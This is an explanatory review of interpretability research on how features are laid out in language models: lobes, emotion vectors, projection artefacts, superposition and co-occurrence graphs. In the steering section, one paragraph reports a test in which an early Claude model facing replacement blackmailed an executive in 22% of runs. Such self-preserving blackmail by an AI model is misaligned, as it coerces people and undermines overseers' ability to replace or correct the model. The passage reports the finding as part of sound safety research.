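At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions. They applied spectral clustering to their counts of how often latents at layer 12 fired in the same 256-token blocks. This method treats the latents as a network, with co-activation as the strength of each link, and cuts the network where the links are weak. The researcher chooses the number of groups. Li and colleagues called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

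When Li and colleagues divided the latents into two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. To find out what each lobe responded to, they ran 10,000 documents of known type through the network and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents active in each block of text.

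Since direction played no part in forming the lobes, any match with direction is informative. Li and colleagues tested for a match in two ways:

- They clustered the latents again, this time by decoder cosine, and measured how much one set of groups reveals about the other. The score was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the cosine groups.
- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the 20% of latents that they had kept out of training. It beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

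The advantage of phi over the other measures held on both tests, but every measure of co-activation found the lobe for code and mathematics.

The two huge numbers show that the match is not an accident, but they don't measure how close it is. With 16,000 latents, shuffled labels give scores so near zero that even modest agreement is hundreds of standard deviations away. Chance is also an easy baseline to beat, because both tests would probably succeed even if latents for code only pointed somewhat away from latents for prose, with no finer organisation. Li and colleagues claim the match only for fairly coarse groups.

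### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated all the decoder directions in a layer as a cloud of points and tested whether it was round. The test uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which the cloud varies most, then the axis at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A round cloud has about the same variance along every axis.

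The actual clouds are elongated. The variance along the k-th axis falls roughly as a power law, k^α, over the 100 longest axes. The exponent α was −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The hundredth axis therefore has about 11% of the variance of the first at layer 12, compared with about a third at layers 0 and 24. Variance declined much more slowly for the network's own activation vectors than for the decoder directions.

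Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but they don't claim to have explained any of the structure they found. The elongation is a more secure result than the clustering, which is harder to interpret. They measure clustering as the gap between the cloud's entropy and that of a Gaussian cloud with the same variances, so more clustering should give a higher value. Yet they describe the middle layers both as strongly clustered and as having lower values.

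### Dense clusters and missing opposites

Spectral clustering puts every latent in some group, whether or not it belongs there. HDBSCAN, a density-based method, groups points that are packed more tightly than their surroundings and labels the rest as noise. When researchers ran it on decoder directions for Gemma-2-2b, it labelled more than 90% of the latents as noise in every layer. It placed more latents in clusters in GPT-2 small, but only about 35% even in the best layer.

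The clusters it did find are often easy to understand. One in GPT-2 small contains 17 latents for compass directions, and another contains latents for days of the week along with one for "yesterday". But a cluster can form around a word with several meanings. Five latents for different uses of "side" ended up together, as did latents for percentage points, points in a game and points of direction.

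This is consistent with the existence of lobes, because latents for code can lie mostly on one side of the space without forming a compact cluster. Some of the noise may also come from the method, because density is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, where most pairs of directions are almost equally far apart.

A test of 20 pairs of antonyms in Gemma-2-2b, at layers 10 and 20, found no consistent sign that latents for opposite meanings point in opposite directions, so direction may not encode meaning as simply as a map suggests. The average cosine for the antonyms was close to that of randomly chosen pairs. The latents that did point in opposite directions were usually unrelated. At layer 10, for example, the most opposed pair had a cosine of −0.99, but one latent was labeled as the word "Great" in titles and the other as questions about measurements.

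The most closely aligned pairs were often just as puzzling. A latent labelled as weather and outdoor conditions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with one labelled as scientific terminology. A language model wrote these labels from examples of each latent's activity, and some are probably wrong. The extreme pairs are therefore weaker evidence than the average over antonyms.

Opposites have a lot in common, which helps explain the result for antonyms. "Happy" and "sad" are both emotions, and people use the words in similar sentences. Suppose the direction for "happy" is e + v and the direction for "sad" is e − v, where e is what they share and v is what distinguishes them. If e and v have the same length and are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is 0. Subtracting e from both leaves v and −v, which have a cosine of −1.

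In this picture, the negative of "happy" isn't "sad", because subtracting "happy" also removes the part the two share. In a small steering test consistent with this, researchers subtracted the "happy" direction while Gemma-2-2b answered "How are you?". Of 20 replies, 15 showed no change in mood and only 2 became sadder.

### Emotion vectors

Opposites do point apart in a map that starts by subtracting what emotions have in common. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built the vectors from labelled stories rather than from an SAE, in four steps:

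1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activation vectors in each story from the 50th token on, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
3. They averaged these over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
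4. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties of the text, they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts, enough to account for half of the variance there.

The researchers chose the 171 concepts in advance, so the map can't reveal an emotion concept they hadn't thought of. An SAE learns its latents without a preset list of concepts, but nobody knows beforehand what those latents stand for.

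Fear lies close to anxiety on the resulting map, and sadness lies close to grief. The vectors for joy and sadness have a negative cosine. Some pairs must have negative cosines because subtracting the average makes the 171 vectors sum to zero, but this doesn't determine which pairs they are. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters, one contained joy and excitement, another sadness and grief, and another anger and hostility.

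The longest axis of the map accounts for 26% of the variance and corresponds to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second accounts for 15% and corresponds to arousal, or how intense it is. Psychologists often treat these as the two main dimensions of human emotion. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, positions on the first axis correlated with rated pleasantness (r = 0.81) and positions on the second with rated arousal (r = 0.66). Together the two axes account for 41% of the variance, so a plot of them leaves out most of the differences among the vectors. Arousal was also less stable, and in some layers was spread over the second and third axes.

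The arrangement also appears in models other than Claude. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on six versions of Google's Gemma 2, in three sizes, each with and without the training that turns a model into an assistant. The correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and from 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal.

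Hollowell also found that, on average, seven to eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its cluster. But clusterings from different random starting points agreed only moderately, scoring 0.66 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 means identical. Neighbours mostly stay together while the borders between clusters move, so the list of an emotion's neighbours is more trustworthy than the division into ten families.

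Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories for both studies, so some of the agreement between Claude and Gemma may come from how that model writes about emotions.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found the same two axes with a different method. They started with 211,000 texts labelled by emotion, then looked for the combination of directions that best predicted the model's own valence and arousal scores. Positions along these axes correlated with human ratings of about 44,000 words, a far larger sample than 45 emotions. But because Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to valence and arousal, their result can't show that these are the dominant dimensions. The PCA results are better evidence for that, because PCA uses no ratings.

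### What a flat picture distorts

PCA draws a flat map by keeping two axes and discarding the others. Two points that are far apart in the picture are at least as far apart in the full space, but two that look close may differ greatly along a discarded axis. Most pictures of dictionaries use t-SNE or UMAP instead. These methods are designed to keep each point's neighbours near it, and they distort other distances to do so.

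The first step in t-SNE is to turn the distances from each point i into probabilities of being its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, the sum runs over all points other than i, and σᵢ adjusts to how crowded the surroundings of i are. The method then moves points around in two dimensions until similar probabilities computed there match the originals as well as possible.

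This formula loses some of the information in the distances. Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the probabilities, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because σᵢ adjusts. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses these properties to prove that a t-SNE picture with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation.

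The problem is serious for decoder directions. Suppose 100 latents form two groups, with a cosine of 0.05 within each group and 0 between them. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so it is 1.9 within groups and 2 between them. Subtracting 1.8 from both gives 0.1 and 0.2, and multiplying by 10 gives 1 and 2, which are the squared distances for two groups with a cosine of 0.5 within each group and 0 between them. t-SNE would therefore draw the same picture for a barely detectable grouping as for a very strong one.

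Each point's neighbours are in the same order in both cases, so a t-SNE map can correctly show which latents are nearest to one another without showing how near they are.

Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE is unstable when all points are almost equally far apart. Changing squared distances by 1% or less was enough to produce completely different pictures. They proved that t-SNE can't show one point as far away from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. An unusual latent may therefore appear similar to other latents when it isn't. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE does display clusters that are compact and well separated. It is more likely to show false or exaggerated structure than to miss clusters this distinct, though it can miss clusters that are less compact or less separated.

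UMAP has similar problems. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two latents for music albums in Gemma-2-2b that were true nearest neighbours but appeared apart in the UMAP picture. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) lists reading them as real distances among the common misuses of both methods.

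Yan and colleagues propose drawing a graph instead of a two-dimensional map. Their method covers the latents' directions with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a latent. One node contained latents for sugar, honey and bee, and so connected food with animals. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where the graph showed many smaller ones. The graph avoids reducing thousands of dimensions to two, but it depends on the chosen size of the balls.

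UMAP starts from random positions, so running it several times can show that a map is unstable, but a stable map can still be wrong. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) tested 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs each. For some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. But a simple Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters, gave almost the same picture every time, with the same false patches of high and low density. Adding 1% to 5% random noise to the data before each run, and then taking the median position of each point, reduced the false patterns.

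None of this affects the tests for lobes, because Li and colleagues ran them on the original directions and used t-SNE only to illustrate the result. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues used cosines to define neighbourhoods, although statements about which clusters are next to each other depend more on the picture.

### Whether the network uses the layout

Even an accurate map might show patterns that would appear without any learning, so a pattern is informative only if a suitable random control lacks it. Earlier work found that categories such as animals form regular shapes in a model's unembedding space, with a corner for each member. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this is trivially true in spaces with many dimensions. Random collections of unrelated words form the same shapes, and the categories still form them when random vectors replace the trained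 ones.

The emotion map passes that test, since shuffled ratings would not correlate with its axes at 0.7 or 0.8. But part of the pattern is present before the network has computed anything. Hollowell built a second set of emotion vectors from the embedding table, the list of fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The main axis of these vectors correlated with human valence ratings at about 0.5, though the correlation with arousal was not significant. The embedding table already reflects differences between the words in happy stories and the words in sad ones.

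The similarity between models may also reflect the words that go with each emotion rather than a computation the models share. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one Gemma model's emotion vectors to another's, using four-fifths of the emotions, and tested it on the rest. The map typically placed a held-out emotion closer to its own counterpart than to any of the other 170 emotions. Vectors from the embedding tables did at least as well. Sofroniew and colleagues call the layout unsurprising. They expect a simple embedding model might find something similar, and treat the map as a check that their vectors are meaningful.

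Nearness also need not matter to the network, since later layers can read two features separately even when their directions almost coincide. To show that a layout matters, researchers have to move an activation vector within it and find that the output changes as they would expect from the layout, as they have done with interventions on the circle of weekdays.

Steering shows that individual emotion vectors affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and calculated a preference score for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose activation without steering was most strongly associated with preference also tended to have the largest effects when added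 (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, and some evidence that valence matters to its choices. The experiment doesn't test whether the distances between emotion vectors matter.

In one case, the map would have been a poor guide to behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test scenario in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that it was about to be replaced and had the chance to blackmail the executive responsible. It did so in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, but so did weakening the "nervous" vector. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and intense, so valence and arousal would place them on the same side of the map, yet they had opposite effects on blackmail.

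## Why related features end up close together

Learned features with related meanings often point in similar directions, as the maps of Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma-2-2b show. The early theory of superposition would suggest the opposite, because related features are often active at the same time, which is when interference does the most harm. Later work found that interference between features that tend to occur together can be useful, and that much of the layout comes from which words appear near each other in text.

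### Spreading out to limit interference

The early account comes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Each network compresses a list of feature strengths f into a shorter vector Wf, then rebuilds the list as

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b holds one constant, or bias, for each feature. Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. The network also reads feature i by projecting onto wᵢ, so it can't tilt its readers away from neighbouring features.

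Suppose all features matter equally and only feature i is active, at strength 1. Its own reading is ‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ, which should be 1. The reading of any other feature j is wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ, which should be no more than 0. Summed over all the features, the loss is

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The loss from missing features falls as the network represents more features, and the loss from interference rises as their directions overlap. But the ReLU removes negative readings, so with zero bias, the overlap between two directions more than 90 degrees apart adds no loss. With a negative bias, the same is true of directions slightly less than 90 degrees apart. In a linear network, which has no ReLU, negative overlaps also add to the loss, and representing more features than the network has dimensions never reduces the total.

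When features are sparse and independent, training spreads their directions out, much as electric charges on a sphere repel each other. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and the directions formed small regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Different shapes lay at right angles to one another, so each feature interfered with only a few others. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular shapes were at least partly specific to the toy networks.

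### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that were not independent. In anticorrelated sets, only one feature could be active at a time, and the networks learned to represent these features in opposite directions. This arrangement produces the least error, because the features' overlap is negative and they never cancel each other out.

The features in a correlated set were either all active or all inactive. When a network had two correlated pairs and two dimensions, training put the members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs, there wasn't enough room for this, so the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. In a larger network with two sets of ten features and ten dimensions, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between features from different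 sets.

The hexagon appeared only when the features were rare. All six directions stayed distinct when each pair was active on up to about 5% of inputs. At 25% to 50%, each pair merged into a single direction, which represents the combined strength of the two features but not how much each contributes.

In these toy networks, features that occur together end up close only if the network is short of dimensions. This doesn't fully explain why many related latents lie at graded distances from the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The toy data had no graded relations, since two features either belonged to the same set or were independent. In text, words occur together to varying degrees. For example, "January" appears often with "February" and less often with "August".

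Correlations between inputs also make the layout of features more consistent across training runs. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the cosines between features in one toy model were compared with those in other, separately trained models. They correlated at 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, and at 0.80 to 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated.

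### When interference helps

A newer account starts from the same toy network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the reading of a feature into two parts:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal from feature i itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other features. If the other features are unrelated to feature i, the sum is noise, but if they tend to be active when feature i is, it is evidence that feature i is present.

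The smallest case is a network with one dimension and two features that always occur together at the same strength. If each feature has a weight of 1/√2, the squared weight and the product of the two weights are both ½, so the network reconstructs each feature as half of itself plus half of the other. Both reconstructions are exact because the two features are always equal. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas they would need to add up to 2 if each feature had its own dimension.

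Sharing a direction fails when only one of the two features occurs. The network then reconstructs both at ½, which is too low for the feature that is present and too high for the one that is absent. No later step can correct this, because the compressed vector is the same whichever feature occurred. The table compares the shared direction with the opposite directions described earlier (weights 1 and −1), with biases at zero.

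| Features present | Readings with a shared direction | Squared error | Readings with opposite directions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| The first only | ½ and ½ | ½ | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Among cases where at least one of the two features is present, let p be the share where both are. The average error in these cases is (1 − p)/2 if the features share a direction and 2p if they point in opposite directions, so sharing a direction gives a lower error when p is above 20%. Two independent features that each appear on 1% of inputs have a p of about 0.5%, so they should point in opposite directions. Which arrangement is better therefore depends on the data, even when the network and loss are the same.

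A larger group of features can share dimensions and still be distinguishable. For example, there might be twelve features, one for each month, whose strengths form a vector that always lies in a single plane once each feature's average is subtracted. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle in that plane, a linear network with two dimensions can keep the plane and discard the rest, as PCA would. The twelve months then have different directions, each with a squared length of 2/12, or 1/6, so a month's own signal supplies a sixth of its reconstruction and the other eleven months supply the rest.

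Prieto and colleagues show that this holds generally for linear networks. Whenever the feature strengths lie in a subspace that the network preserves, the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, a fixed fraction of the feature's true strength. In real text, the strengths lie only approximately in a small subspace, and the part outside it causes errors, including false readings of absent features. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false readings. A network can therefore use some interference and filter out the rest, even on the same feature.

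### Why weight decay favours sharing

Weight decay, which is common in training language models, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. To read each feature from its own signal alone, a network needs ‖wᵢ‖² to be about 1, so the sum for d features is about d. If the network instead projects onto m dimensions, the matrix WᵀW has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of these eigenvalues, which is m. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 instead of about 10,000.

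The solution with smaller weights isn't always as accurate, because its accuracy depends on how well the data fit into m dimensions. Weight decay makes the weights smaller but increases this error.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features with circular correlations to find where the switch between the two solutions occurs. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circle as a linear one. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension, and the weights no longer reflected the correlations. Elhage and colleagues had also found that the arrangement depends on the number of dimensions, with correlated features at right angles wherever there was enough room.

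### The bag-of-words experiment

To test this on real correlations, Prieto and colleagues needed data whose features they already knew. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed stop words and prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each of the 1.6 million training samples is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network is trained to compress this list and reconstruct it. Each word is one feature, and its column of W is its direction.

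With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. As the theory predicts, the clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

The evidence for the clusters is a set of UMAP plots, coloured by categories that a language model proposed and the researchers corrected by hand. A t-SNE plot looked similar, but both methods can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so how the plots change from one network to another is more informative than any single plot.

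The months provide a more exact test. Months that are close in the calendar appear together more often in WikiText, and PCA on the twelve month entries of the raw data already gives a circle. So does PCA on the twelve directions learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions. The directions for related words line up with those for their months, so "December" raises the value read out for "Christmas". A passage that mentions every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because the contributions from months on opposite sides of the circle nearly cancel.

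A separate linear decoder recovered the months from the compressed vectors with an R² of 0.98, although no two months were at right angles. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, meaning that the features overlap but a decoder without a ReLU can still recover them. The high R² alone doesn't show that the overlap helps, because a linear decoder could also recover months that overlapped only slightly.

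Comparing how well a word is reconstructed in its actual context and when it is the only word present gives better evidence that interference helps. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on real samples but near zero alone. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out samples that contained it, and the same was true of "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word present, its reconstructed value was only 0.2 instead of 1. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every sample, through words such as "barometric".

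As a made-up example of how the ReLU and the context can work together, "Beatles" could have a squared length of 0.5 and a bias of −0.6, and a passage about the band could contribute 0.6.

- If the passage contains the word, the reading is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.5.
- If the passage doesn't contain it, the reading is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so there is no false alarm.
- If the word appears in a recipe, the reading is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

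The network fails to detect the word in the recipe. Adding the word to a given context can change the reading by at most the squared length of the word's direction, however much the context contributes. So when a feature's direction is short, the network relies heavily on neighbouring features to infer whether the feature is present, and it detects the feature least reliably in unusual texts.

In the network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, where only a decoder with a ReLU recovered them. The threshold was an R² of 0.5, and the other 5,405 words presumably fell below it with both decoders. The figure of 522 does not measure how many words benefit from interference. Very frequent words can have nearly a dimension each and still count as linear if they overlap with something. "Beatles" benefits a great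 deal from its context but still needs the ReLU to prevent false alarms.

A word can also have a sensible position on the map when the network represents it poorly. Even words reconstructed with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters by meaning. Prieto and colleagues explain this as a best guess from correlated words. In their account, the network has learned which region a word belongs in but keeps little of what distinguishes it from its neighbours. This may also happen in language models, in which case a latent's neighbours would be easier to identify than its exact meaning.

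As the researchers added dimensions, some groups of words spread apart sooner than others. The months approached right angles to one another, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept an ordered layout. Longer passages had the opposite effect, concentrating the variation in the data in fewer directions and allowing a linear decoder to recover more of the network's output.

The clusters and circles also appeared with another text collection, OpenWebText, and in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. But that transformer's task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is again a bag of words. The result therefore holds in a different architecture, but the experiment didn't test whether next-word prediction would produce it. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is much simpler than a language model. They also have no complete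 theory of when useful interference outweighs filtering, and they leave networks with separate readers for future work.

### Words that keep the same company

Word embeddings show a more general link between text statistics and directions. The skip-gram method in the program word2vec learns two vectors for each word, w for the word itself and c for its use as a context, meaning a word that appears near another. Training adjusts the vectors to distinguish real word–context pairs from random ones, with k random pairs for each real pair. The score for a pair is the dot product w·c.

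The best score is the logarithm of how many real occurrences of the pair there are for each random one. From this, Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived

w·c = log(P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. For example, if a pair occurs 40 times where chance would produce 2, its PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. With k = 5, the dot product should be log 20 − log 5 = log 4, or about 1.4. Training therefore factorises a table of co-occurrence statistics into two sets of vectors, although the method never builds the table.

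The formula is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value. With fewer dimensions, training finds an approximation in which errors on frequent pairs are weighted more heavily.

In the ideal solution to skip-gram training, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a context determines the dot product of their vectors. If two words have the same PMI with every context, their vectors have the same dot product with every context vector, and when the context vectors span the space, the two word vectors must be identical. The words don't have to occur together, as long as they occur with the same other words. Two spellings of a name might never appear in the same sentence and still end up with nearly the same vector. Training may not reach the ideal solution, and Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that skip-gram training brings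 similar words together.

An experiment by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, shows how much shared company can do. They first explain the circle of months. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the number of months between them, the main axes of variation are a sine and a cosine of the time of year, which together trace a circle. They then deleted every month–month entry from the co-occurrence table for English Wikipedia and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from what was left. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.)

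This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The table covers 25,000 words, and only 144 of its 625 million entries are for pairs of months. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So text statistics may explain a pattern even among features that rarely occur together, because those features may occur in similar contexts.

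In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory from circles to other symmetries. One of their tests uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Two chords occur near each other about as often when both are transposed or inverted, and a table that treats this symmetry as exact explains 82% of the variation in how often chords occur together. They used this table to predict the layout of the chord embeddings, including the circle of fifths from music theory. The predictions matched the learned embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98. Chords have no dictionary meaning, so in this case the co-occurrence statistics alone are enough to produce the layout.

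Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings, but they found similar layouts in large language models, where the vector for a word also depends on the sentence. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer. Their theory doesn't explain how this happens.

### Structure that comes from the task

Some patterns appear even when no two inputs occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues explain these patterns by distinguishing presence coding from value coding. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is present, and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, and a linear probe can read off the number. If a network stores latitude and longitude along two directions, plotting its cities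 along those directions gives a map, even though the network doesn't need to store any city in superposition.

They trained two networks to demonstrate this. The first received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to output which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. The second added two whole numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 2 gives 1. No pair appeared more than once in the data, so the inputs had no correlations that could produce a map or a circle.

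A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. The number network had learned sines and cosines, which put the numbers on circles. The researchers then removed parts of each network's embeddings to see which parts it used.

| Embedding | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.9% | 100% |
| Value-coding directions only | 93.2% | 94.0% |
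| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions, but most of the accuracy depended on them. Here the layout is part of the computation, because the network can find a direction on the map by subtracting the cities' coordinates, which it couldn't do if their positions were arbitrary.

The data could still have played a part even though the inputs were uncorrelated. Two neighbouring cities lie in almost the same compass direction from most other cities, so the correct answers for both are similar. This resembles two words that appear in the same contexts, except that the similarity is in the answers the network must give.

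Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a layout matches how often the features are active together, and they take a mismatch as a sign of value coding. A match is less informative, because a model could have learned a circle of months from text and also use it to count months. A mismatch can also mislead, since the months kept their circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all joint occurrences of months. A stronger test is to remove the directions and see whether the model can still do the task, as in the table. Storan and colleagues distinguish the circles that networks learn for modular addition from those that come from text statistics, even though the same mathematics describes both.

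### How the autoencoder changes the picture

Maps of language models show the latents of an SAE, and the SAE has its own ways of handling overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the overlap that actually occurs between two latents by multiplying three quantities:

effective interference = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × (how often both fire) × (average product of their strengths when both fire)

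If two latents have a cosine of 0.3 and fire together on 1% of tokens, with an average activation product of 4 on those tokens, their effective interference is 0.3 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.012. If they never fire together, it is zero, however close their directions are. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls interference between features that rarely or never occur together "incidental", as opposed to "structural".

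Suppose an SAE has to read each latent along its own decoder direction, with no bias and no rescaling. If two latents with cosine ρ are active at strengths z₁ and z₂, the reading of the first is z₁ + ρz₂. This is correct only if ρ is zero, so training pushes the decoder directions of latents that fire together towards right angles. An SAE with fewer restrictions can instead compensate for the extra ρz₂ by subtracting its average with a bias or shrinking the encoder vector. If it has separate encoder vectors, as the usual SAE does, it can also tilt them away from other latents' decoder directions. The two decoder directions can then stay close together.

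Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. In the most restricted versions, pairs of latents that were often strongly active together had cosines near or below zero. In versions with a bias, rescaling or separate encoder vectors, many such pairs had positive cosines. The cosine between two latents therefore depends partly on the SAE's design, so a map from a restricted SAE might show two related features at right angles when another SAE would put them close together.

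The overlap has a sizable effect on reconstructions. The squared length of a reconstruction from two latents is z₁² + z₂² + 2ρz₁z₂, where the last term is their interference. In SAEs with separate encoder vectors, the absolute values of these interference terms added up to 40–50% of the average squared length. Positive terms outweighed negative ones, leaving a net contribution of 15–25%.

Costa and Tolooshams call positive terms constructive, but they caution that the sign doesn't show whether the overlap makes the reconstruction more accurate. In the bag-of-words experiment, the true features were known, so it was possible to confirm that context improved their reconstruction. The true features behind an SAE's latents are unknown, so the same check isn't possible, and splitting one feature among several latents would change the interference even if the network stayed the same. The theory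 also assumes that the set of active latents stays fixed, which holds only for small changes to the input or the weights.

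## Graphs of features: links by co-occurrence and by causal influence

Researchers use graphs to record which latents usually fire together and which cause others to fire, relations that a map of directions can't show. Each latent is a node, and the weight of an edge gives the strength of the relation between two latents. In a co-occurrence graph, an edge means that two latents tend to be active in the same places in a text. In a causal graph, it means that one latent raises or lowers the activity of another in a later layer.

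### Latents that fire on the same token

The lobes in Gemma-2-2b came from cutting a co-occurrence graph into a few large pieces. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), looked for much smaller groups in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran text through the model and recorded which latents were active on each token. In GPT-2, they ignored strengths below 1.5 to reduce noise.
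2. They used the Jaccard similarity between the two latents' sets of tokens as the edge weight.
3. They deleted all edges below a threshold, which they raised or lowered until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents.
4. They treated each connected group that remained as a cluster.

For example, suppose the edges A–B, B–C and C–D have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 leaves A, B and C in one cluster and D on its own. A and C are in the same cluster even if they never fire together, because both have a link to B.

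The graph is sensitive to details of this procedure. In Gemma-2-2b, so many latents fired on the marker at the start of each text that the search produced a very high threshold. Clarke and colleagues therefore had to exclude such markers.

Most latents had no edges. The researchers compared dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents for one layer of GPT-2, and found less co-occurrence and smaller clusters in the larger dictionaries. The clusters therefore depend on the dictionary as well as the network.

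Many clusters have a hub, a latent that fires with several others. One GPT-2 cluster contains a latent for each day of the week and a hub that fires alongside any of the seven when the day's name has no space before it. This role is visible only when the hub is examined together with the other latents, because on its own it seems to be a second latent for Tuesday.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes "feature families" with the same shape, in which a parent latent fires with each of its children but the children rarely fire with one another. The parent, which is the hub, represents a broader concept, whereas the hub of the weekday cluster marks a detail of spelling, so a cluster's shape alone doesn't show what its hub means.

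Clarke and colleagues applied PCA to the activation strengths of a cluster's latents to see what the cluster represents as a whole. One cluster in Gemma-2-2b activates on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Its hub latent is active throughout, and two of the other latents divide the range from "some" to "all" between them.

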